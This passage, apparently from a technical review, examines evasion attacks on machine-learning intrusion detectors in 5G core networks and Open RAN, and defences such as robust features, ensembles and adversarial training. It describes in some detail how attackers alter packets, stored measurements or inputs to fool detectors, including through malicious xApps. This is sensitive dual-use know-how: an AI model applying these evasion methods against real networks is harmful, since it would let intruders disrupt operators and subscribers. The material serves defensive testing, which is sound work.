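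The two sets of runs may have differed in more than scaling. COPOD and ECOD depend on the order of the values in each feature, which scaling doesn't change. Yet COPOD's detection of modification packets fell from 100 to 33 per cent, and its ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose from 0.860 to 0.871. Something else probably changed, perhaps the way the software filled in missing values. A tester should keep everything except the scaler the same before crediting it with an improvement.

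Combining robust detectors also didn't produce a robust ensemble. HBOS, kNN, PCA and ABOD each had an evasion rate of zero with scaling, but the ensemble that combined them with INNE had a rate of 98.4 per cent. The cause may be the final classifier, which compares each new set of five scores with sets from its training data and, with the paper's settings, responds only to very close matches. An altered packet whose scores resemble nothing in the training data may therefore be classified as benign by default. If so, a simpler rule, such as raising an alert when any robust member does, might resist the attack better, but with more false alarms.

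### Why 0 per cent can mislead

Eight scaled base detectors had evasion rates of 0.2 per cent or less. The next table shows how they handled unaltered traffic, according to Manca and colleagues' heat map.

| Scaled detector | Floods caught | Deletion | Modification | PDN-0 fault | Restoration-TEID | Benign packets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| COPOD | 52% | 0% | 33% | 50% | 100% | 9% |
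| ECOD | 52% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| kNN | 52% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | under 1% |
| ABOD | 52% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | under 1% |
| Isolation forest | 100% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 50% | 12% |
| PCA | 78% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| GMM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32% |

HBOS has the highest F1 score, but with scaled features it detects only floods. Floods make up 1,026 of the 1,085 test attacks, so detecting all of them and no other attacks gives a recall of 0.946, which is what HBOS scored. With raw features, it also detected every modification and Restoration-TEID packet. Scaling made it miss both classes but lowered its F1 only from 0.978 to 0.903.

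A simple limit on the message rate would catch most floods without any learning, so kNN is more useful than HBOS despite its lower F1. It caught every modification, PDN-0 and Restoration-TEID packet and wrongly flagged about one benign packet in 4,732. But these classes contain very few packets. Catching all 12 modification packets is consistent with a true recall as low as 78 per cent, even if the 12 are independent.

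GMM caught every attack but raised too many false alerts to be usable. Its precision was 0.418, so its 1,085 correct alerts came with about 1,085 × 0.582 / 0.418 = 1,511 false ones, or 32 per cent of the benign test packets. An evasion rate of zero does not show on its own that a detector is useful, because one that flagged every packet would have the same rate.

The paper reports an evasion rate of zero for COPOD, even though on raw features the detector missed 513 of the 1,085 attacks before anyone altered them. The rate could be zero if it leaves out those 513, and the paper's formal description of the attack does start with a packet that the detector has already caught. However, the paper defines the evasion rate over all altered attack samples.

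The LODA results point to the second answer. On raw features, LODA caught 59 attacks (a recall of 0.054), and random search had an evasion rate of 5.3 per cent. No whole number of packets out of 59 gives that rate, since three would be 5.1 per cent and four 6.8, but 57 or 58 out of 1,085 does. On scaled features, LODA caught 256 attacks and the evasion rate was 22.6 per cent, which also fits 1,085 and not 256. This arithmetic assumes that the detection and evasion figures come from the same packets and the same trained detector. A tester should confirm the count in the team's released code before comparing these rates with any others.

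If the rate does count every attack, the search made COPOD's 513 missed packets easier to detect. That could happen because the search replaces the fields in *J* from the start and, as described, never tries the original packet, which a real attacker would send. It is safer to count an attack as missed if the detector passes either the original or any altered version, which puts COPOD's failure rate at 47 per cent or more.

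An evasion rate of zero can also mean that the search for evasions was too weak. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* addresses this problem using general internet traffic. Its random forest and XGBoost classifiers still detected over 99 per cent of attacks altered by a query-based search, so the researchers also solved the evasion problem exactly, as a mixed-integer program. This confirmed that the classifiers were robust to the changes the attacker was allowed to make.

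An exact check is much easier for HBOS because its score is a sum with one term per feature. A tester who has the model can choose the lowest-scoring allowed value for each field in *J* separately. If that combination still scores above the threshold, no packet within those limits can evade the detector.

### The missed deletions and the validation set

On raw features, all twelve base detectors missed all 13 deletion packets. Hoger and Owezarski (2026), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection in 5G Networks through Continuous Time Graphs*, offer a likely explanation. They sort attacks on the core by whether they leave traces in a message's content, the order of messages, or the pattern of who contacts whom, and they class a flood of deletion requests as visible only in the order. A forged request to delete a real session looks much like a genuine one, so a detector that reads single packets can't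 tell that the session should have continued.

Yet on raw features all four ensembles caught all 13. The validation set probably explains this. Manca and colleagues trained the ensembles' final classifiers on it and say it contains no malicious packets, but their table lists 1,085, including seven deletions. The table is more likely to be right, because the team chose the classifiers' settings to maximise F1 on this set, and F1 is not meaningful without attacks. The fourth training guideline also allows attacks in validation data.

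In that case the ensembles are supervised classifiers built on anomaly detectors and trained on labelled examples of all five attacks. The validation and test sets have equal numbers of attacks and differ by one benign packet, which suggests that the team split one pool of packets in half. If so, packets from the same flood would appear in both sets. The F1 of 0.997 to 0.999 therefore measures how well the ensembles recognise the kinds of attack they were trained on, and it isn't comparable with the scores of detectors trained only on benign traffic. A fairer test would leave one kind of attack out of the validation set and check whether the ensemble still detects it.

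### Scores, queries and packets that nobody sent

The genetic search needs the detector's score for each trial and the software that turns packets into features. An intruder who can forge PFCP messages would probably not have these.

The random search shows how much access to a detector's scores matters. One blind try had an evasion rate of zero against 14 of the 16 detectors using raw features and 15 of the 16 using scaled features. The exceptions were LODA in both cases and feature bagging on raw features, at 47.1 per cent. The experiment leaves out attackers with intermediate access, who might make many blind tries or see only whether an alert follows. A tester should add both, since they are more plausible than an attacker who sees scores.

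Queries are also riskier for an attacker on a live network than in the experiment. Attacking all 1,085 test packets could take up to 108,500 queries per detector. If each trial packet is a working attack, as the compliance rule requires, an attacker who tests deletion requests on the real UPF is already deleting sessions and raising alerts.

The most important limitation is that Manca and colleagues altered feature values but did not rebuild the results as replayable traffic. They acknowledge this, although their conclusion says that the altered attacks evade detection without losing their effect. The conditions of feasibility and compliance are assumptions built into *J*, and nobody tested them by sending the packets to a UPF. If *J* included the session identifier in a deletion request, for example, the search could replace it with a common value that matches no active session, and the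 packet would evade detection but delete nothing. The paper doesn't list *J*, so readers can't rule this out.

The evasion rates are therefore good evidence that the detectors' scores are easy to manipulate, but weaker evidence that an intruder could attack a real core unnoticed. To get stronger evidence of the second claim, a tester would have to replay the altered messages against an emulated core and apply the earlier checks for altered packets.

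### Replications and other core protocols

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the *SAGE-5GC* results. The flow-based PFCP dataset described earlier would be a useful second test because its features include rates and durations, which single packets lack.

Tests on other core protocols mostly check whether a detector finds attacks and rarely check whether an attacker can hide them. Hoger and Owezarski built a dataset covering PFCP, GTP-U (which carries subscriber traffic) and HTTP/2 (which core functions use among themselves). An emulated core produced about 1.2 million benign messages and 130,000 attack messages in four hours. They randomised the attackers' identities and mixed attacks with benign traffic throughout the recording to keep detectors from learning shortcuts.

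Their detector represents each packet and each of its field values as points in a graph, adds them in order of arrival, and estimates how likely each link is. An unlikely link is treated as suspicious and shows the analyst which field is responsible. Because the graph keeps the order of messages, it contains information about deletion floods that is unavailable to a detector that examines packets one at a time. But they chose the detector's 41 features because these were characteristic of the attacks in the dataset, which makes the test easier than detecting an unfamiliar attack. None of the ten attacks adapts to the detector.

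Garg and Amaral Cejas (2026) come closer to an evasion test in *Unsupervised Cross-Protocol Anomaly Analysis in Mobile Core Networks via Multi-Embedding Models Consensus*. They studied SS7 and Diameter, two signalling protocols used in older generations of mobile networks, together with GTP. They merged each subscriber's messages into one record per minute and created anomalies by swapping one group of fields, such as location codes, between two records. Each message was still valid on its own, but the merged record was inconsistent. Six models voted on each record. Of the 219,294 records, 44.15 per cent were flagged by at least one model, which is far too many to investigate, and 0.97 per cent were flagged by all six. Every record flagged by five or more models was one of the artificial anomalies.

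The swaps were chosen without using the detector's scores, so the experiment does not measure an evasion rate. It does suggest that checking session deletion requests against the phone's other signalling could make the attack on PFCP harder, because even a convincing forged request could be caught if that signalling shows no reason for the session to end.

*Devilray* (2026) tests detectors of fake base stations, which trick phones into connecting to them, with many versions of the attack itself instead of changes to individual fields. Some detectors read NAS, the signalling between a phone and the core, and others read RRC, the signalling between a phone and a base station. After retraining on some versions, average recall on unseen versions that make phones switch cells rose from 27 to 63.3 per cent for NAS and from 50.8 to 95.8 per cent for RRC. Retraining on the version that the detectors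 handled worst pushed the NAS detector's false-positive rate to 15 per cent, so testers who repeat an evasion test after retraining also need to repeat the test on benign traffic.

Some attacks target other learned models in the core. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), for example, examines phones that move deceptively to mislead the NWDAF model that predicts where subscribers will go. The *5G Core GTP-U Attack Dataset* would suit a test closer to the one on PFCP. It supplies five classes of attack as both packet captures and feature tables, so a tester could alter the packets directly and then recompute the features, which the PFCP experiment did not do.

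## Testing detectors in the open radio access network

A detector that runs as an xApp, an application on Open RAN's near-real-time controller, usually reads measurements that another app has collected and stored. An attacker who can change those stored measurements can mislead the detector without altering any traffic.

### How an xApp gets its data

*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes the path of the data in a system that moves phones between cells to balance the load:

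1. **Reporting.** Base stations send performance measurements to the controller over an interface called E2.
2. **Storage.** A monitoring xApp writes the measurements to the shared data layer, a database that other apps on the controller can use.
3. **Detection.** An anomaly-detection xApp reads each phone's records at regular intervals and reports unusual phones to a traffic-steering xApp.
4. **Action.** The traffic-steering xApp decides what to do, and another xApp sends the command back over E2.

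If a malicious app has permission to write to the database, it can change a record after the second step, so the detector reads a false value even though the base station reported a true one. False values can also enter earlier. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of Open RAN data, describes attackers who use many hijacked phones to send misleading measurements. An attacker who controls a base station, or the link from it, can also falsify reports. A check when reports reach the controller might catch these false values but would miss anything altered in the database afterwards.

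The near-real-time controller makes decisions in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time controller, which runs rApps, takes more than a second, and often minutes or hours. On the faster controller, an attacker has to change a record before the target app reads it, and repeat this as each cycle brings new data. The slower controller gives the attacker time to calculate a separate change for every input, and each wrong decision lasts longer.

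*Machine Learning-Driven Anomaly Detection for 5G O-RAN Performance Metrics* (2025) puts the detector in an xApp and leaves training, model updates and explanations to an rApp. This makes alerts fast, but the explanation may arrive after the network has already acted.

### When "KPM poisoning" is really evasion

False key performance measurements (KPMs) poison a model only if it is trained on them. If a detector only uses them to make a decision, the attack is evasion, although research papers often call this "KPM poisoning" too.

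Evasion and poisoning need different defences. Cleaning the training data does not stop a false report that arrives after training. However, the same report can be used for both attacks if the operator later retrains on stored records, so a tester should find out where records go after the detector has used them.

### Gradient attacks on stored inputs

*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind of attack. The target was an xApp that classifies radio interference, not an intrusion detector. The xApp works from images of the signal, and the base station uses its output to choose a remedy, such as changing frequency.

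A malicious xApp altered the images in the shared database. It had white-box knowledge of the target neural network and used the FGSM and PGD methods explained earlier. Before the attack, the target was 99.9 per cent accurate on 2,400 synthetic test images in three classes. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero at a perturbation size of only 0.04, while strong FGSM attacks reduced it to about 33 per cent, no better than random guessing. Both attacks also sharply reduced accuracy on a public dataset of recorded interference.

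In a simulated 5G network, the errors made the base station choose the wrong remedy, so capacity fell and data loss rose. The study shows how a false record can lead to a bad control decision. It gives little evidence about how an attacker would get access, because the team used a simple web server in place of the shared database and assumed that the malicious app could write to it.

### A black-box attack that meets the time limit

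Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, do not assume that the attacker knows the model. Their malicious app carries out a transfer attack, using a substitute model trained on the target's inputs and decisions. They tested the attack on an interference xApp and a power-saving rApp. Neither is an intrusion detector, although the xApp performs the related task of detecting jamming.

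The attacker could not calculate FGSM changes fast enough to alter every image. Each calculation took 1.4 seconds with MobileNetV2 as the substitute and 4 seconds with DenseNet121, so 64.5 and 87.5 per cent of the images, respectively, would have reached the xApp unaltered. The team therefore calculated a single "universal" change in advance and added it to every image. The table shows the xApp's accuracy under both methods, ignoring the delay.

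| Substitute and type of change | Size 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, separate change for each image | 91.8% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| DenseNet121, universal change | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| MobileNetV2, separate change for each image | 96.5% | 89.9% | 63.6% | 48.9% | 38.2% |
| MobileNetV2, universal change | 99.3% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 59.8% |

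The universal change solves the timing problem but has to be large. It had almost no effect at a size of 0.1, and at 0.5 it can shift a pixel by up to half its full range. The attacker had also observed the xApp's decisions on 3,000 images, as many as the whole dataset contains. An attacker with fewer examples, or examples from a different cell, might make a worse copy.

The team then tried the MobileNetV2 universal change on a working radio testbed with a jammer. The xApp failed to recognise the jamming, the base station didn't adapt its transmissions, and errors rose while throughput fell. Accuracy in the table never fell below 59.8 per cent, but if half of the test images contained jamming, the xApp could score that while missing about 80 per cent of it and raising no false alarms.

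Another version of the xApp read four numbers instead of images: signal quality, throughput, error rate and transmission setting. It was also vulnerable, and its inputs are more like those of the radio-based intrusion detectors described earlier. The attack limits the size of each change but doesn't keep the four values consistent, so a check for impossible combinations might catch some altered records.

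The power-saving rApp decides which cells to switch on or off according to how busy they are. Measurements in the study's dataset are 15 minutes apart, which gave the attacker time for slower methods. PGD took almost 30 minutes to alter 500 inputs, so an attacker could alter about 250 between measurements. In an emulated network, the attack made the rApp switch off two of the six extra-capacity cells at a busy time, and throughput dropped sharply. An attacker would have the same time to prepare against an intrusion detector that ran as an rApp.

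Adversarial training made the attacks harder but didn't stop them, even though the defenders had the advantage of training on altered samples made with the same substitute model the attacker used.

### Altered signalling records and language models

Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, tested detectors for "blind" denial of service, in which an attacker disrupts a phone's service by sending connection requests that carry its temporary identity. The dataset contained 1,016 signalling messages from a testbed with four phone models and from a network emulator. It originally contained only three attacks, and the researchers added 17 more.

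They then altered five messages, two from attacks and three from normal traffic, by replacing some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. A malicious xApp with access to the shared database could make the same change. They tested ten versions of an autoencoder, an anomaly detector that learns to reconstruct normal data. Each version read a different number of consecutive messages at a time, from one to ten. Most had F1 scores above 0.75 before the alterations, but all ten crashed at the first altered message.

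Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with no extra training for the task, handled every message without crashing, but its F1 score was only 0.087 to 0.319, depending on how many messages it processed at once. At the highest score, detecting all 20 attacks would have meant raising about 85 false alarms.

The study therefore shows that the language model doesn't crash, but not that it resists evasion. Only two altered messages belonged to attacks, and Dayaratne and colleagues don't report whether the model detected them. The crash also has a simpler fix, because the standards define the valid message names and a few lines of code could reject an unknown name, raise an alert and keep the detector running. The researchers warn that error handling might cause the detector to skip altered messages, but it wouldn't if the software treated every unreadable message as suspicious.

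### Are language models fast enough?

In that study, Llama took an average of 0.03 seconds per message when it read one new message at a time, and 0.07 seconds when it read ten together. Both times are within the controller's upper limit of 1 second but too slow for a 10-millisecond cycle. The model also required an expensive data-centre processor, an Nvidia A100. If it handled messages one after another, it could process between 14 and 33 a second, so a flood of signalling could create a queue just when the detector was most needed. Processing several messages in parallel would help, but a tester should measure the delay under a flood as well as the average.

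*From Description to Detection* (2025) compared four locally run language models on the same kind of attack. Llama again averaged 0.03 seconds and detected attacks best. DeepSeek-R1 took 6.7 seconds, far over the limit. Mistral and Phi averaged under 0.01 seconds but raised many false alarms. Some language models are therefore fast enough for many xApps. Accuracy was the larger problem in these tests, though newer models may do better.

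A language model can also help without having to meet the limit. In *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs*, Chatzimiltis, Shojafar and colleagues (2025) put a small neural network in an xApp to detect distributed denial of service from 14 measurements at three points in time, with an F1 score above 0.96. A language model in an rApp then explains the alert in plain words and suggests a response. On present evidence, this seems a better division of work, because a slow or mistaken explanation doesn't delay or change the detector's decision.

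### Has an attacker with write access already won?

All three attack experiments start with a malicious app that can write to the shared database. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that sets the specifications, requires the controller to authenticate an xApp before granting such access, and the controller can limit each app to the data its role needs. Yet Dayaratne and colleagues reported in 2024 that a study by the alliance's security group had found databases without authentication or authorisation, so a particular product may not enforce the requirement.

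Apps may also have broader permissions than they need, such as permission to change measurements they only need to read. Gajjar and colleagues add that approval checks can miss malicious code that stays inactive until after installation, and that most controllers don't monitor how running apps behave.

An attacker with this much access may have no need to fool a machine-learning detector by carefully altering its inputs. The malicious app that Dayaratne and colleagues described in 2024 can send commands to base stations, so it could disrupt the network directly. It could also flood the controller's internal messaging system and cut off other apps.

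Third-party apps make it easier for an attacker to get limited access. Operators may come to choose xApps from something like a phone's app store, and malicious apps regularly get through the checks on phone app stores. For example, a malicious xApp that cleans up measurements would need to write to the database but would have no permission to control base stations. By feeding false values to another app, it could cause actions that it isn't allowed to take itself. Hiding an attack from a detector is also less conspicuous than shutting the detector down.

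The objection is therefore strong against an attacker who controls the whole platform, but weaker against one who controls a single app with limited permissions. None of the experiments measured how easily a malicious app would pass an operator's approval process. A tester should start with the apps' actual permissions and list every app that can change the detector's input data.

If only the monitoring app can write those records, a malicious app running alongside it can't carry out these attacks as the researchers designed them. It may still be able to read the inputs and decisions and copy the model, but the attacker would need another way to deliver the false values, such as a hijacked phone, a radio transmitter or a compromised base station.

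### Checking messages, measurements and apps

*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) combines three defences and tests them on FlexRIC, a near-real-time controller, connected to a commercial network emulator.

| Defence | What it checks | Detection | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message inspection | Incoming E2 messages, for patterns from 100 known attacks | 100% | 0.13 ms per measurement report |
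| False-measurement detector | Sequences of ten measurement records | 98.0% to 99.4% of false records | 0.15 ms per record |
| App attestation | Whether a running app's code still matches a trusted copy | Every code injection tested | About 0.67 ms per megabyte of app, outside the control cycle |

The perfect score for message inspection is unsurprising, because the emulator inserted patterns that the inspector's rules already covered. Like other signature rules, these can miss a changed pattern, as the researchers acknowledge.

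The false-measurement detector is a neural network that learns how values change over time. To test it, the team multiplied the average and spread of selected phones' measurements by 1.2 to 1.5. The network caught nearly all the false records and wrongly flagged 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the true ones. But the attacker didn't adapt the changes to evade the detector, and the emulator didn't include fading or other radio effects that make real measurements vary.

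The network's inputs also included the time and each phone's identifier, which could act as shortcuts if the same phones were targets in training and testing. A tester could check this by removing both inputs and using different phones in the test. Even the lower false-alarm rate would produce about 180 false alarms an hour with 500 phones that each report once a second. If an operator sets the system to block any base station whose measurements look badly wrong, an attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose to cut a base station off from the controller.

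Attestation detects changes to an app after approval, but it would not detect an app that was malicious from the beginning, because the trusted copy would contain the same code. The measurement check has a similar gap because it examines reports only as they arrive, before storing the accepted ones in a shared database. The framework assumes that the controller is secure, so an app with permission to write to the database could alter a record after the check. In that case, the framework would not stop the attacks in the three experiments.

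In a further test, the defences delayed data to a real intrusion detector, an xApp that looks for signalling storms. These occur when a radio unit repeatedly switches on and off, forcing many phones to change cells. With 50 phones, the data arrived an average of 7.3 milliseconds later than without the defences. With 500, the average delay was 76.7 milliseconds and the maximum 79.5. The delay with 500 phones is acceptable for an app that runs once a second but not for one with a 10-millisecond cycle. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the number of phones, it would reach about 0.77 seconds with 5,000 on the same equipment, though faster processors or smaller models could reduce this.

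The framework lets the most time-sensitive apps skip the measurement check and read the original reports, so those apps are unprotected from false values. The experiment also didn't measure whether the storm detector caught more attacks with the defences than without them. To find out, a tester could falsify measurements during a storm, first before the check and then in the database after it, and count how many storms the detector misses in each case.

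## Making detectors harder to evade

If a detector fails an evasion test, its defender can change the features it uses, how it learns, or how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Changing the features usually takes the least effort and can make some attacks impossible.

### Features that are costly to change

The linear flood detector described earlier scores each sender separately, by its packet rate, its packet size and the server's replies to it. An attacker can exploit this by splitting the flood among forged senders, as in the earlier PFCP example. With three senders, each sends 100 packets a second and draws about 33 replies, for a score of 0.77, far below the threshold of 2.0. The server still receives all 240,000 bytes a second.

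Suppose the defender adds a feature that measures the total traffic reaching the server, which normally averages 400,000 bytes a second with a standard deviation of 100,000. The flood raises the total to 640,000, or 2.4 standard deviations above average. If the detector raises an alert at 2 standard deviations, the attacker has to keep the flood below 200,000 bytes a second, however many senders share it. The attacker could still wait for a quiet hour, when more traffic fits under the threshold, but the server also has more spare capacity then.

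A defender can sort features by who sets each value and what an attacker would lose by changing it.

| Feature | Who sets it | Cost to the attacker of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between packets | The sender | Time, which matters little to a scanner but weakens a flood |
| Packet size | The sender | Almost nothing, if the attack still works with padding |
| Total traffic reaching the target | All senders together | A weaker flood |
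| Delay that the service tolerates | The network | A break-in |
| Record's position in the capture file | The recording software | Nothing, because live traffic won't match the training file anyway |

Dropping a feature that attackers can easily set may reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic. In *Wild Networks*, a channel-quality model lost almost no accuracy, but a detector with fewer useful features could lose more. Rescaling the features can also help, as it did for some of the detectors in *SAGE-5GC*.

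Dropping a feature fails as a defence if the remaining features depend on the same behaviour. For example, dropping a flow's duration achieves little if the detector still uses its packet rate, because an attacker who pauses between packets both lengthens the flow and lowers its rate.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several detectors so that an attacker has to fool more than one. Suppose three detectors each miss 30 per cent of altered floods and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of benign flows, on a network with a million benign flows an hour. If their mistakes were independent, raising an alarm whenever any detector flagged a flow would miss 2.7 per cent of the altered floods and produce about 3,000 false alarms an hour. Requiring at least two detectors to agree would cut the false alarms to about three an hour but miss 21.6 per cent of the floods.

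| Rule | Altered floods missed | False alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 30% | 1,000 |
| Alert if any of the three flags the flow | 2.7% | about 3,000 |
| Alert if at least two flag it | 21.6% | about 3 |

Detectors that read the same features rarely make independent mistakes. Attacks that Debicha and colleagues built using substitute models fooled all four kinds of detector, whichever algorithms the substitute and the detector used, and the ensembles in *SAGE-5GC* failed even when most of their members resisted the attack. Combining detectors that read different sources of data is more promising, because reshaping packets to fool a flow detector may not hide the attack from one that reads radio measurements. Fard and colleagues combined those two sources but tested the combination only on unaltered attacks.

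Each member adds computation, and the ensemble can't produce a result until enough members have finished. If an attacker knows that the ensemble raises an alert whenever any member does, they can aim each change at the member whose score is currently highest relative to its threshold.

### Adversarial training as two loops

*Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation* (2024) gives the usual formulation of adversarial training, in which the model learns from correctly labelled altered samples, as a min-max problem. In the notation used earlier, it is to

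minimise over θ the average, across all training samples (*x*, *y*), of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)].

The inner loop, in brackets, keeps the model fixed and searches, usually with PGD, for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer loop adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered samples. Training alternates between the loops because every adjustment to the model can change which alterations work best.

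In the linear example, the inner loop with ε = 0.6 lowers all three features and brings the flood's score from 3.1 to 1.96. The standardised reply rate falls from 1.0 to 0.4, losing 60 per cent of its signal, while the packet rate falls from 2.0 to 1.4, losing only 30 per cent. The outer loop would therefore tend to shift weight towards the packet rate. It could also lower the threshold from 2.0 to 1.9, which would catch the altered flood but also flag any benign flow that scores between those values.

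Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training, because each update needs ten extra gradient calculations. The finished detector runs at the same speed as one trained the ordinary way.

The detector is protected only against changes within the limit that the inner loop searched, here 0.6 standard deviations per feature. With the threshold at 1.9, a flood altered with ε = 0.7 scores 1.77 and passes. Splitting the flood among three senders changes the packet rate by 2.0 standard deviations and the reply rate by 1.33, both far outside the limit, so the detector never trained on anything like it.

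A model trained on FGSM alone can also learn to resist FGSM's single step without becoming robust to smaller or more careful steps. Because FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of each change, the changes themselves can contain information about the label. A model trained on many such samples can learn to rely on this information, which real attackers have no reason to include.

### Adversarial training for tree models

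Thompson and Suomalainen (2025), in *GAOR*, tried adversarial training on random forests and XGBoost. They used 5G-NIDD and an older dataset of non-mobile traffic. Their abstract calls the older dataset CIC-IDS2019, but it is almost certainly CIC-IDS2017, because they say it was recorded in July 2017 and their data link leads to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's page for IDS 2017.

Tree models have no useful gradient, so the inner loop needs a different search method. GAOR builds on A2PM, which records the range of values each feature takes in each class and which categories occur together, then alters samples within those limits. A2PM chooses which features to change by adding or removing one at a time. GAOR replaces this step with a genetic algorithm, which compares many sets of features at once.

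Thompson and Suomalainen write that the search evolves the altered samples themselves and keeps those that evade detection most often. But the software they name, GeneticSelectionCV, selects features, and they also describe using genetic search to tune the models' settings. It is therefore unclear how much of the search went into making the samples better at evading detection.

They tested the models with ZooAttack, from IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. It uses zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates gradients from scores in the way described earlier. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026) gives the estimate for feature *i* as

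[*f*(*x* + *h*e*ᵢ*) − *f*(*x* − *h*e*ᵢ*)] / 2*h*,

where *f* is the model's output and *h*e*ᵢ* is a small change to that feature alone. The altered samples came from attacks on two models, XGBoost and LightGBM, another kind of boosted trees. The table shows the share that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Samples from the attack on XGBoost | Samples from the attack on LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
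| Random forest | 100% | 40% |
| Random forest with GAOR | 60% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 80% |
| XGBoost with GAOR | 40% | 100% |
| "No model" | 100% | 0% |

GAOR made the detectors worse in three of the four comparisons and improved only XGBoost against the LightGBM samples. Thompson and Suomalainen suggest that overfitting or the change of features may explain the losses, and conclude that XGBoost benefits more from this kind of training than random forests do.

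The results are too weak to support even that. Every figure is a multiple of 20 per cent, which would happen if each test had only five samples. The "no model" control scored 100 per cent on the XGBoost samples, so a perfect score on them is not evidence of robustness. The comparison may not be between hardened and ordinary models, since, according to the text, the base model also trained on "minimax adversarial samples".

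According to the abstract and conclusion, greater robustness reduced detection accuracy. But according to the discussion, both the base and GAOR models are highly accurate, with an area under the curve of 99 per cent, and the large falls are on altered samples. Those falls reflect a failure to gain robustness, not a loss of accuracy caused by gaining it. The study therefore doesn't establish how much accuracy on unaltered samples a tree-based detector loses through adversarial training.

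The features that most influenced the models' decisions on 5G-NIDD, "sequence" and duration, raise another doubt. If "sequence" is the Argus sequence number discussed earlier, it reflects a flow's place in the recording. An attacker can also increase a flow's duration just by waiting.

ZOO is also a poor test of trees. A tree's output is constant between cut-offs, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. An attack designed for trees instead takes the cut-offs from the model. These divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, so a solver can find the nearest region that the whole forest classifies as benign. The mixed-integer program in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* did this kind of exact search, and a tester with access to the trees should prefer it to ZOO.

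### Robust federated training on 5G-NIDD

*Federated Learning with Adversarial Optimisation for Secure and Efficient 5G Edge Computing* (2025) applies adversarial training at every participant in a federated system. Each client alters its own traffic records with FGSM at ε = 0.1 and trains a small neural network to minimise a weighted sum of two losses,

λ × (loss on unaltered samples) + (1 − λ) × (loss on altered samples).

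The server averages the clients' models, giving more weight to clients with more data. The researchers divided the data evenly among 5 to 40 clients and trained for 100 rounds.

| Clients | Accuracy on altered samples (ε = 0.1), standard training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.54% | 92.79% |
| 10 | 61.25% | 96.81% |
| 40 | 69.13% | 99.44% |

The hardened and standard models were about equally accurate on unaltered traffic. Adversarial training gives a large gain, but the gain depends on the perturbation size. With 40 clients, the hardened model's F1 score was 99 per cent at the size used in training, 80 per cent at 0.2 and 54 per cent at 0.3. The standard model scored 46 per cent at 0.3, so most of the advantage was gone at that size.

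At a smaller perturbation size of 0.01, the hardened model's F1 was 94 per cent, five points lower than at 0.1. An attacker who can change a feature by up to 0.1 can also change it by 0.01, so a detector can't be more robust to attacks limited to 0.1 than to attacks limited to 0.01. The model may have learned to recognise the patterns that FGSM produces at exactly 0.1. If so, the score of 99.44 per cent overstates its robustness.

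The study didn't test an attacker who adapted to the defence. The altered test samples came from the same one-step method as the training samples, and the researchers left PGD and two other stronger attacks to future work. Their figures also count mistaking one kind of attack for another as an error. They removed the Seq column but don't list Offset, which is suspected to be a file position, among the removed columns.

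In a later version, Zafar, Legg and White (2026) add feature selection and run tests with clients whose data differ. They report scores above 92 per cent in every such arrangement, while standard federated learning fell to between 20 and 30 per cent at ε = 0.3. Their result is much better than the earlier 54 per cent at the same ε, with only a marginal reported loss on unaltered traffic. The features and the training both changed, so it isn't clear which caused the improvement. Their abstract doesn't mention an attacker who adapts to the defence.

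### Spectre-Fed

*Spectre-Fed* (Ullah, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with two other defences for federated detectors on networks of connected devices. Clients give equal weight to the losses on unaltered and altered samples. They also add a small amount of noise to their updates to make private data harder to infer, and reduce the noise as training continues. The server uses robust aggregation to limit the effect of malicious updates.

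Ullah and colleagues say that earlier systems lost 5 to 15 per cent of their accuracy to adversarial training or privacy noise, and that theirs avoids this loss. Their system classified 99.72 per cent of unaltered samples correctly, 0.01 percentage points less than it did without the added defences. Accuracy was 99.34 per cent under FGSM at ε = 0.01, and 99.59 per cent when 20 per cent of the clients trained on false labels.

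An attack of size 0.01 is very weak. In the 5G-NIDD study, the federated model with no adversarial training had an F1 of 93 per cent at that size and 70 per cent at 0.1. The two studies may scale their features differently, so 0.01 could mean a hundredth of a feature's range in one and a hundredth of a standard deviation in the other. Even so, a fall of 0.38 points at 0.01 doesn't show what would happen at 0.1.

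The abstract does not mention a test against an attacker who knew the defence. It also reports on evasion and false labels separately, although an attacker who controls a client could combine them.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs

A detector normally labels every input benign or malicious. The defender can add a third label, "suspicious", for inputs that fail a separate check. The check might test whether the input obeys fixed rules, such as that the byte count must match the number of packets times their average size, or measure how far the input is from anything in the training data.

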